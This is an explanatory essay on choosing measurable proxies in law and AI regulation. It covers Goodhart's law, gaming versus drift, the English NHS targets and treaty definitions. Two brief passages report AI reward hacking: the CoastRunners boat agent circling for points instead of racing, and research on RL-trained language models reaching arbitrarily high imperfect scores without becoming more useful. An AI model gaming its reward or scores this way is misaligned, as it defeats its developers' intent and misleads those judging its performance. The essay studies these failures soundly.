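# Choosing measurable proxies for governance concepts that resist gaming

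## What is a proxy in a rule, and why do rules use them?

A proxy, in law and regulation, is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of its target concept, the thing the rule is really about. Speed limits use miles per hour in place of dangerous driving, and licensing laws use age in place of maturity. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use the amount of computation that went into a model in place of the harm the model could do. The threshold is the value of the proxy at which a duty begins or ends. Legislators choose proxies because a police officer, for example, can measure speed but not danger. However, the proxy never matches the target concept exactly, and people who want to avoid the duty can sometimes change the number without changing anything else.

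### Wording and purpose

The usual example of the problem comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", and that human invention keeps adding to the penumbra. Because the facts do not come already classified, someone has to take responsibility for deciding each debatable case.

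Lon Fuller, a legal theorist who replied to Hart in the same journal, challenged the core cases, where the word clearly applies. Suppose some patriots mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, yet hardly anyone would think the rule was meant for it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller had a cleaner example. A station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. This example is cleaner because the passenger is asleep by any definition. Schauer also notes that the truck example depends on words having a meaning apart from the rule's purpose, since a memorial bed of poppies would have raised no puzzle.

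A numerical proxy helps with Hart's bicycle but not with Fuller's truck. If the rule banned "anything heavier than 200 kilograms" instead of "vehicles", it would clearly allow bicycles and roller skates, but it would still ban the truck on its pedestal.

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not reach, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose does reach. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, applies both terms to Hart's ban on vehicles in a park. If the only purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the ban is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. Nobody can judge how well the wording fits without knowing the purpose, and the real purpose may be a mixture of safety, clean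 air and quiet whose proportions the drafters could not have stated.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) uses the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. Legislators know when they pick the number that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and that plenty of adults do not. For Schauer, the number becomes a rule only when it is "entrenched", meaning that officials apply it even when it gives the wrong result. If officers let every sensible fifteen-year-old drive, sixteen would be only a rule of thumb. Some wrong results are therefore part of having a rule at all and do not make the rule defective. However, as DeCew noted in a review of Schauer's book on the subject, each counter-example still raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

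Schauer suggests in a footnote that officials can correct over-inclusion on the spot more easily than under-inclusion. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can admit a well-behaved guide dog and few people will mind, but an official who stretches the sign to cover bears and pigs seems to be claiming a power that nobody granted. Schauer hedges this point because it depends on a view about which misuse of official power is worse. If it is even roughly right, regulators have the least authority to act when a company slips just under a threshold.

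### Rules and standards

Schauer compares two sets of instructions to a police officer. Under the first, the officer may ticket only drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour, and has no say over what speed is too fast. Under the second, the officer must "ensure safe driving", which includes deciding what speed is too fast. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* restates Schauer's contrast as "Speed Limit 55" versus "drive safely". Some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is not, so the speed limit will produce errors that "drive safely" would avoid if everyone applied it perfectly. But the speed limit is far easier to follow and enforce.

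"Speed Limit 55" is a rule in the lawyer's narrow sense because it is precise and its content is fixed in advance. "Drive safely" is a standard, an evaluative phrase that someone applies to the facts afterwards.

Montana has tried both a numerical speed limit and a general standard. *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an account by the local radio station KMPT, says the state had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until the national limit of 55 mph arrived in 1974, and returned to the old standard in 1995. In March 1996 a highway patrol officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph in a nearly new sports car, on a dry road, in daylight, with almost no traffic. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there but offered no opinion on what would have been safe. When the case reached the state's highest court, the judges asked the Attorney General what speed would certainly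 be lawful on a clear day, on a dry road, in a car in good working order. The Attorney General answered that it depends. About 190 officers were on the roads, each applying their own judgement.

The Montana Supreme Court, in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), struck the speed provision down as too vague. The statute required drivers to consider traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead, but did not specify how to weigh these factors. The judges observed that determining a safe speed requires calculating sight distances and stopping distances. Highway engineers normally do that calculation and post the result on a sign. The court left the offences of reckless and careless driving alone, so it was not objecting to standards in general. It held only that the state could not punish speed by itself without telling people what speed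 was allowed. The vote was 4–3, according to KMPT.

The legislature adopted numerical limits the next year. A later version of the statute, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, combines the two approaches. It sets limits of 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways, and still requires drivers to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. A driver doing 60 on ice is within the numerical limit but violates the standard. Even a careful driver on an empty road may not exceed the limit, except by up to 10 miles per hour when overtaking.

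Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains the choice between rules and standards in economic terms. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the content beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey one must work out what it requires, and a court must then do the work again. The choice therefore depends a lot on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard, and saves *s* each time somebody has to apply it. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds *F*/*s*. If *F* is $1 million and *s* is $50, that takes 20,000 applications, which the drivers of one state would reach very quickly under a traffic rule. A law about the most advanced AI models governs a small number of companies and might never be applied that often, but each dispute under it would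 cost much more than $50 to settle, so a rule might be cheaper even with fewer applications.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard gets its detailed content only after the act, too late to guide it. He distinguishes how early the law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A rule can have forty sub-clauses, and a court can apply a standard crudely. So a legislature that dislikes the over-inclusion of a simple threshold can write a more complicated rule and accept the extra burden, instead of falling back on a standard like "drive safely".

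A rule can also do without a proxy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the foundation of American competition law, makes contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade" illegal without setting a market share or price at which the prohibition begins. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites it as a successful law that pursues its purpose directly.

### Governance misspecification

The institute itself contributed a name and a comparison with a problem AI researchers have in setting goals for their systems. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game, *CoastRunners*. They wanted it to win races, but placing in a race was awkward to reward, so they rewarded points, assuming that an agent collecting points would finish the course quickly. The agent learned that it could score far more by driving in tight circles and picking up the same bonuses repeatedly,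 while crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

AI researchers distinguish three descriptions of such a system. The ideal specification is what the designers want (win the race), the design specification is what they build in (collect points), and the revealed specification is what best describes the resulting behaviour (circle and crash). The counterparts in a law are its purpose, its wording, and its effect once courts and officials have interpreted and enforced it. The institute calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule's effect fails to serve its purpose because the rule relied on a bad proxy.

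Vagueness is a separate problem from misspecification. "Vehicle" is unclear at the edges, but the park rule may still serve its purpose well. A clear rule can also be badly misspecified. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a common household appliance and wrote detailed definitions around them. The definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Less than six years after the Act passed, the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied its music from hard drives. A federal appeals court found that the Act did not cover the device. The judges acknowledged that this reading would gut the law but said the text allowed no other.

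Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American statute on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of terminology from the same institute, distinguishes between these cases. A proxy term can be wrong from the start, as Nevada's was, because the drafters misunderstood the technology, or it can begin as a fair stand-in and stop serving the law's goals as the technology changes.

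Misspecification is a useful word for the result, but it covers failures with different causes. The institute chose its historical cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often proxies fail or how many have worked for decades.

### Gaming and drift

For anyone choosing a proxy, the most important difference in cause is between gaming and drift. Gaming means changing the proxy's value to gain an advantage without a matching change in the target concept. Drift is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the world, not by anyone trying to defeat the rule.

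Suppose a town requires a yearly fire inspection of every restaurant with 50 or more seats. The seat count is a proxy for the target concept, a room where a fire would endanger many people. An owner with 52 seats is gaming the rule if she takes out three chairs and lets the same crowd stand at the bar. Drift can happen without any owner removing a chair, for example if people take to eating on their feet over ten years, until rooms with 30 seats regularly hold a hundred customers.

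Drift and gaming both leave crowded rooms uninspected, and a town council might not be able to tell them apart from fire statistics alone, but the remedies differ. The council can correct for drift by lowering the threshold to 20 seats, which should work until habits change again. If owners are gaming the rule, a lower threshold mostly changes how many chairs they put into storage, so the council would do better to count something they can't alter as easily, such as floor area. Gaming also tends to shift the rule's coverage in one direction, while drift can shift it either way. Owners have no reason to game their way into an inspection, so gaming leaves a rule under-inclusive when the threshold triggers a burden. When it triggers a subsidy, people game their way in.

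States do this too. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union was soon found to be planning a system that sent missiles along an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* interprets "in orbit" as having completed at least one circuit, so on its reading the system complied with the treaty while still allowing a strike from space. A ban that named "fractional orbital missiles" followed in 1979. The general tendency of a measure to stop working once people have a stake in it is called Goodhart's law.

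### How developers train a language model

Many of the proxies in AI policy are facts about how a developer made a model. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text and code through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct token would have been more likely. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. The pretrained model can continue a piece of writing fluently, and post-training turns it into a dependable assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts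 tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. All of this is arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute, the quantity behind the compute thresholds in AI laws, is the total number of operations used to train the model. For pretraining, a common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total measures the amount of work, whereas the operations per second that chip makers quote measure speed. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month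 or fewer chips in a year.

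## Why do proxies fail once decisions depend on them?

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Economists can measure money in several ways, such as counting only cash and current accounts or adding savings deposits. Each central bank chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes this episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Some breakdown was unsurprising after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74, but in most countries the relationship failed worst for the measure that the central bank was trying to control. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will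 tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a joke and based it on a few observations, not a theory.

The pattern plausibly arose because banks and their customers had alternatives. If a central bank restrains one kind of deposit, banks can offer another kind that customers use in the same way. The total for the restrained kind then falls, even though people spend as much as before.

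The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics at about the same time. Campbell's law, quoted in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), holds that the more an indicator is used in social decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will attract, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's example in 1976 was school tests. Under ordinary teaching, tests give a fair picture of what pupils know. When teachers aim for higher scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse. Goodhart's remark covers only the first of these effects, the loss of information.

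Most people know a third version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart was describing the collapse of a relationship between two quantities, money and income. A central bank that controls total bank deposits can still count them accurately. Strathern's wording leaves out the second quantity and turns Goodhart's "tend to" into a flat statement, so it seems to condemn every number used as a target. Goodhart's version is more useful to someone drafting a rule, because it directs attention to the relationship the rule depends on and to the people who could disturb it.

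### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways pressure on a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism comes from measurement error. Suppose an inspectorate gives factories a safety score. The score is the factory's true safety plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One factory scores 4. Since the two parts have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for the 4, and on average each contributes 2. The factory's expected true safety is therefore 2. In general, the expected true value is the score multiplied by

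Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)),

which here is one half. If the error had a variance of 2, the expected true value would drop to about 1.3. An inspectorate that picks out the top scorers does get safer factories than average, but they are only half as safe as their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the one mechanism that nobody can avoid, because every inexact measure has some error in it.

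Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, put the typical death rate in surgery, for example, at about 2 per cent, so low that one extra death changes a surgeon's yearly figure dramatically. A surgeon whose true rate is 2 per cent and who performs 100 operations a year has a 13 per cent chance of a year with no deaths and a 14 per cent chance of a year with four or more. A regulator that rewards surgeons with no deaths and investigates the rest would often be responding to luck.

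Luck may also explain part of what Goodhart saw. A central bank that chooses the steadiest of several relationships will tend to choose one that has been steady partly by luck. When the luck ended, that relationship would become only as unreliable as the others. Luck would not explain why it became less reliable than the ones the bank had passed over, which is what struck Goodhart.

The factory example assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large, but real errors can be very large if a clerk misplaces a decimal point, a sensor jams, or a manager invents a month of readings. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the factories' true safety is still normally distributed, but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out very slowly.

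| Factory's score | Expected true safety, normal error | Expected true safety, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With normal errors, a higher score always means a safer factory on average, but with Cauchy errors this is true only up to a score of between 2 and 3. Beyond that, selecting for higher scores makes the result worse, because expected safety falls back towards the average of zero. A score of 10, for example, is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from an extraordinarily safe factory.

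Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning against an imperfect score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They proved that if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty and be no more useful than the original. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, enough training does make the model more useful. The scoring models they tested seemed to have light tails, so the theorem describes a danger rather than what usually happens. An extremely good score may therefore give a regulator reason to check the measurement before granting an exemption.

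In the extremal mechanism, the relationship between the proxy and the goal is real but holds only within the range where it was observed. Suppose a town finds that, among restaurants with one to three square metres of floor space per seat, those with more space have fewer fire injuries. The town then exempts its roomiest restaurant from inspection. That restaurant is a converted warehouse with ten square metres per seat, a single door and no sprinklers. Nobody tried to fool the town, but it went beyond its evidence by picking the most extreme case. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which makes it least reliable in the most damaging storms.

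The causal mechanism starts with the regulator's own action. Suppose the same town notices that restaurants with a framed evacuation plan on the wall have fewer fires, because careful owners tend both to hang up a plan and to clean the grease out of their extractor fans. If the town sends every restaurant a framed plan to hang, the fans will be as greasy as before. This can happen even to a regulator who understands the system. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a planner may have a correct model of wind speeds and still go wrong by building many windmills in one area, because the windmills change the wind.

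In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different aims changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. All gaming works this way, including the restaurant owner who puts three chairs into storage to escape a fire inspection. Sometimes the regulator creates the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, with some doubt about its truth, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

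Adversaries often exploit the other three mechanisms. For example, a company that is allowed to take the factory test ten times can deliberately worsen the regressional problem by submitting only its best result. If its true safety is exactly average and the errors are normal with variance 1, its best score will be about 1.5 on average, although nothing in the factory has changed.

A regulator would face regressional, extremal and causal failures even if everyone it regulated were honest. Averaging several readings, inspecting extreme cases by hand and trying out a policy on a small scale would help. These precautions help less against an adversary, and much then depends on the manipulation cost, meaning what the adversary must spend to move the proxy without changing what it stands for.

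### Neglect of what nobody measures

A proxy can also do harm when everyone reports it truthfully and it still measures what it did before. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how in 1991, using a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

A safety engineer at a chemical plant closes repair tickets, which her employer can count, and looks for unreported faults, which her employer cannot count. She is willing to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and finds the two tasks equally tiring, so she splits her time as her employer asks, 20 hours on each. Suppose the value of her work is the hours on tickets multiplied by the hours on searching, so each task is useless without the other. The value is then 20 × 20 = 400.

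The employer now adds a bonus for each ticket closed. Every hour she moves from searching to tickets raises her pay and takes no extra effort, so she spends all her time on tickets. She may even work 50 hours to earn more, but the value of her work is then 50 × 0 = 0. In this case, the employer does best by paying no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the work well.

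The result assumes that the engineer will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, that the two tasks compete for her time, and that the unmeasured one matters a lot. If closing tickets helped her find new faults, a bonus could improve both, and if searching were a minor part of the job, a modest bonus might be worth the loss. When the assumptions hold, measuring more of the job isn't an easy fix. According to Bevan and Hood, the model shows that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones would prevent serious distortion. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the job, so that one person closes tickets for a bonus and another searches for faults on a salary.

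A company's safety department is in much the same position as the engineer. If a law attaches a large fine to one number, the company will move staff from unmeasured risks to improving that number.

People sometimes treat a measure as if it were the goal, even when they aren't rewarded for it. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to treat the score on a satisfaction survey as satisfaction itself. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term in 2012, found that managers chose whatever improved the measure even when that worked against the strategy behind it. Paying managers according to the measure strengthened this tendency, but it persisted when the researchers removed that pay or arranged it so that chasing the measure cost the managers money. Paying them on several measures weakened the tendency.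 Paul Black and colleagues later found that giving managers a measure could be enough to cause surrogation.

Surrogation is harder to deter than gaming because the people doing it think they are pursuing the goal. It can also affect the regulator's own staff, who see the number every week and the thing it stands for much less often.

### The English health targets

Several of these effects appeared together in the English health service, alongside large improvements. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. It later rated ambulance services and other trusts too, covering about 600 organisations by the middle of the decade. Each rating combined about 50 targets and indicators, but a handful of "key targets" mattered most. In the first year, 12 hospitals received no stars, and six of their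 chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

Bevan and Hood compared reported performance before and after the ratings began, and compared England with Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings. Their evidence of gaming came from auditors, inspectors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary committee. Nobody had checked the figures systematically, so this evidence shows that gaming happened but not how much. Bevan had some involvement in the system, because he ran the office for performance information at the health inspectorate until 2003. The table combines their findings with figures from Bevan and Hamblin and from a shorter BMJ article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

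| Key target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments: see patients within 4 hours | Share of patients staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period, and kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances: reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Trusts meeting the target rose from 3 of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05 | About a third of trusts had "corrected" response times |
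| Planned hospital admissions: limit the longest wait | Patients waiting over 12 months fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005 | Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records |

The ambulance figures allow the closest look at how much of an improvement was real. If nobody alters the records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer, with no break at 8 minutes. Inspectors plotted the times for every English service and found that some had a bulge or sharp spike just under 8 minutes, then a drop, which implied that somebody had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. To test this, they fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services with a significant break, the recorded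 number fell outside the range that should contain it 95 per cent of the time. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff had been rounding times entered by hand, which is bad record-keeping but not gaming.

Bevan and Hamblin report the inspectors' estimate that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's figure by at most 6 per cent, while reported performance improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999, so the corrections do not account for most of the gain in those services. The estimate does not cover the other kinds of manipulation that staff described. Each service decided for itself which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, although inspectors found firm evidence of this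 only once. The problem also continued after the inspectors exposed it. An audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 services recorded times inaccurately. In Wiltshire, control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors named that service as one of the worst offenders.

The comparison with Wales makes the English gains hard to dismiss. Wales had the same 8-minute target but no star ratings, and its service reached only about half of life-threatening calls in time between 2001 and 2004. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Auditors found that applying English definitions would have changed the number of Welsh life-threatening calls by only 0.6 per cent, so definitions do not explain the difference. Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge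 that the comparison cannot separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of the threat to managers' jobs.

For less urgent calls, the English results look much as Holmström and Milgrom would predict. The star ratings had no target for reaching these patients within 8 minutes, and only one service reached 75 per cent of them that quickly in any year. A minor target was to reach 95 per cent of them within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in the countryside, and the number of services meeting it fell from 18 to 11 between 2001–02 and 2003–04.

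In the worst case, an eye service in Bristol met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The waiting time for new patients may have been accurate, but at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

Targets can also discourage good performance. Bevan and Hood describe two ways this happens, both of which economists had already found in Soviet planning. Reducing either problem tends to make the other worse. A fixed threshold gives anyone above it a reason to slip back towards it. English ambulance services tended to reach 75 per cent and go no further, and some allegedly got there by moving their depots from the countryside to towns, where one ambulance could reach more patients in time. If the authorities instead base each year's target on the previous year's result, managers learn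 to hold back to avoid a harder target later. According to a saying of the time, a sensible Soviet director would fulfil the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the official figures for emergency departments. The share of patients who said they had waited less than four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96 per cent. Spot checks of waiting-list data at 55 trusts found errors, but the auditors concluded that these did not undermine the national trend. The ratings seem to have made emergency care and planned admissions substantially faster. Any harm they did to other parts of the service is unknown, because nobody was measuring those parts.

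The central difficulty in Bevan and Hood's account is that a government that sees only the reported numbers can't tell what lies behind them. A trust that reports meeting its targets may be doing well in every respect, or it may have neglected whatever had no target, satisfied the wording of a target while defeating its purpose, or falsified the figures. The government may not want to know which. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target want to show success, and so may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. Bevan and Hood raise the same suspicion about the missing audits in England, though they do not prove it.

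### Measuring the thing itself

Dan Davies, however, argues in *goodhart's law, slight return* that a rule can avoid Goodhart's law by measuring something people want for its own sake. He notes that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the beginning of modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have thought that all targets fail. The monetary targets of the 1970s used money as a stand-in for inflation, whereas the later ones aimed at inflation directly. Likewise, if a vaccination programme aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases remains a good measure because reducing it is the goal itself. Davies concludes that outputs, the results somebody actually wants, and inputs, the resources used to get them, are not proxies and "can't be gamed". He treats bad measurement of an output as a different problem, and on this view teaching to the test only shows that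 the school has the wrong test.

Davies is right that when the proxy and the goal are the same thing, pressure on one cannot separate it from the other. But the claim about gaming goes too far, because the measurement of that goal is itself a proxy. As a reader commented under the post, no health ministry observes smallpox cases directly. It counts cases that someone has detected and reported, and it can lower that count by testing less or by frightening the people who report.

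The English targets offer a rough test. Ambulance response times are a proxy by Davies's standard, because what patients want is to survive. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests found that 6 per cent of patients reached by ambulance within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that arrival within 8 or 5 minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 per cent. Patients want a shorter wait for an operation for its own sake. Inspectors found altered times in about a third of ambulance services, while spot checks on waiting lists found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts. The difference might mean people are less inclined to fake a result they care about, but the two investigations used different methods, so the comparison is weak.

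The case of the eye patients in Bristol is a more serious problem for the argument. A short wait for a first appointment is a genuine output, and the service delivered it, but patients were harmed because the target left out follow-up care. Davies could answer that the health service should have specified all the results it wanted, but a complete list for a hospital would be very long, and parts of it would have no usable measure.

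Even so, a regulator that measures a result people want for its own sake no longer has to worry that the result will stop tracking the goal, though it still has to worry about false records and neglected tasks. Another comment under Davies's post suggests keeping the people responsible for the result away from the counting, which would partly remedy false records. Central banks answer for inflation, so it would be a mistake to let them compile the price statistics. The English trusts, however, supplied much of the data for their own ratings.

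Some rules cannot be based on outputs. A law meant to prevent a reactor accident, or to stop an AI model from helping someone cause mass deaths, has to rely on something that can be measured before the harm occurs, and that will be a proxy. Davies accepts that most managers have to use indirect measures of some kind, and recommends using several that overlap, replacing them regularly, and investigating a bad reading before imposing any penalty.

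## What should the definition of a policy term contain?

Drafters who have to rely on a proxy should plan for its failure in the definition. One way is to give the definition four parts: an invariant, the proxy, its known failure modes and a fallback definition. The invariant is the part of the target concept that must hold regardless of the technology or the regulated party's arrangements. The known failure modes are the specific ways in which the proxy can fail to match the concept. The fallback definition is the test or procedure that applies when the proxy is missing, disputed or known to have failed.

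Lawyers already use all of these. The definition of a heavy bomber in SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, has something like all four. The treaty text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, first lists the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. This list works as a proxy because an analyst can check it against a satellite photograph. The list would miss any new bomber, so the treaty adds an invariant that covers future types that "can carry out the mission of a heavy bomber" at least as well as the listed ones. To deal with known failure modes, it also includes any bomber type equipped for long-range cruise missiles and excludes the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft that looks much like the Tupolev-95. The fallback is a joint commission,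 where the two governments were to agree on criteria for judging new types.

### Changes that should and should not matter

Drafters can test an invariant by imagining changes to a case. Write C(x) = 1 if the target concept applies to case x and C(x) = 0 if it does not, and let D(x) record in the same way whether the definition applies. Suppose somebody changes the case from x to x′. The definition should then meet two conditions:

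- if C(x′) = C(x), then D(x′) = D(x)
- if C(x′) ≠ C(x), then D(x′) ≠ D(x)

Splitting a dangerous project between two companies, renaming it or moving it abroad usually leaves it just as dangerous, so none of these changes should take it out of the definition. A failure mode is any change that takes a project out of the definition without making it less dangerous.

Suppose a law requires a licence from any company that stores more than 10 tonnes of explosive at one site. The target concept is a site where a single accident could destroy nearby houses, and 10 tonnes is about the right threshold for the explosive in common use.

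| Change | Is the site dangerous (C)? | Does the law require a licence (D)? | Failure mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of 12 tonnes renames the product | Yes, before and after | Yes, before and after | No |
| The owner of 12 tonnes moves 6 of them to another town | Yes, then no | Yes, then no | No |
| The owner of 12 tonnes transfers 6 of them to a second company in the same yard | Yes, before and after | Yes, then no | Yes |
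| The owner of 8 tonnes switches to an explosive twice as powerful | No, then yes | No, before and after | Yes |

The transfer to a second company is gaming, but the switch to a stronger explosive could be innocent. If the whole industry makes that switch over ten years, the law has drifted from its purpose.

If a definition met both conditions for every possible change and gave the right answer in just one case, it would give the right answer in every case, because D would change exactly when C did, starting from the correct case. No proxy is that good, so a more realistic aim is to list the changes that a regulated party could make cheaply and check the definition against each of them.

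Psychologists who design tests have a similar requirement, which they call measurement invariance. People with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of getting each score, whatever group they belong to:

P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait).

An arithmetic test fails this requirement if its problems are written in difficult English, because a recent immigrant will tend to score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at arithmetic. The requirement still allows group averages to differ if one group really is better at arithmetic. Companies can choose irrelevant features, such as their corporate structure, to get a better result, which pupils can't do with their first language. A regulator should therefore expect companies to change such features whenever doing so benefits them.

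Tax lawyers have more experience with people who deliberately change the irrelevant features. Under the doctrine of "substance over form", a court taxes a transaction according to what it achieved, not how the parties labelled it. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it within days, so she received the shares through what the statute called a reorganisation. The US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the statute's wording but upheld the tax, because the new company had no business purpose and the result was the same as if she had received a dividend.

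Drafters can't count on a court to supply the invariant this way. In the early MP3 player case, the judges followed the statute's text even though that left the law with little effect.

### Nuclear weapons "in orbit"

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows what can happen when the parties have not settled the invariant. Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the earth", to install them on celestial bodies, or to station them in outer space "in any other manner". On 3 November 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a "Fractional Orbital Bombardment System". According to the US Department of Defense's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls back. The Soviet weapon would fly only about 100 miles up,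 low enough to escape some American warning radars, and would usually leave orbit before completing a circuit. Its braking rocket would fire about three minutes before impact, and nobody could work out the target until then.

A reporter asked whether the weapon broke the treaty. McNamara replied that the Soviets had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit", and that this orbit was only fractional. The word "full" does not appear in Article IV. The next day Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected in a memo. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the altitude and speed to complete a revolution, and that bringing it down early does not change that.

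Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought Welsh had made an interesting technical point but missed the purpose of the article, which was to stop states from stationing nuclear weapons overhead as a threat in peacetime. Keeny thought the tests were lawful mainly because nobody had evidence of a warhead on board. The State Department went further, telling its embassies in a cable that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

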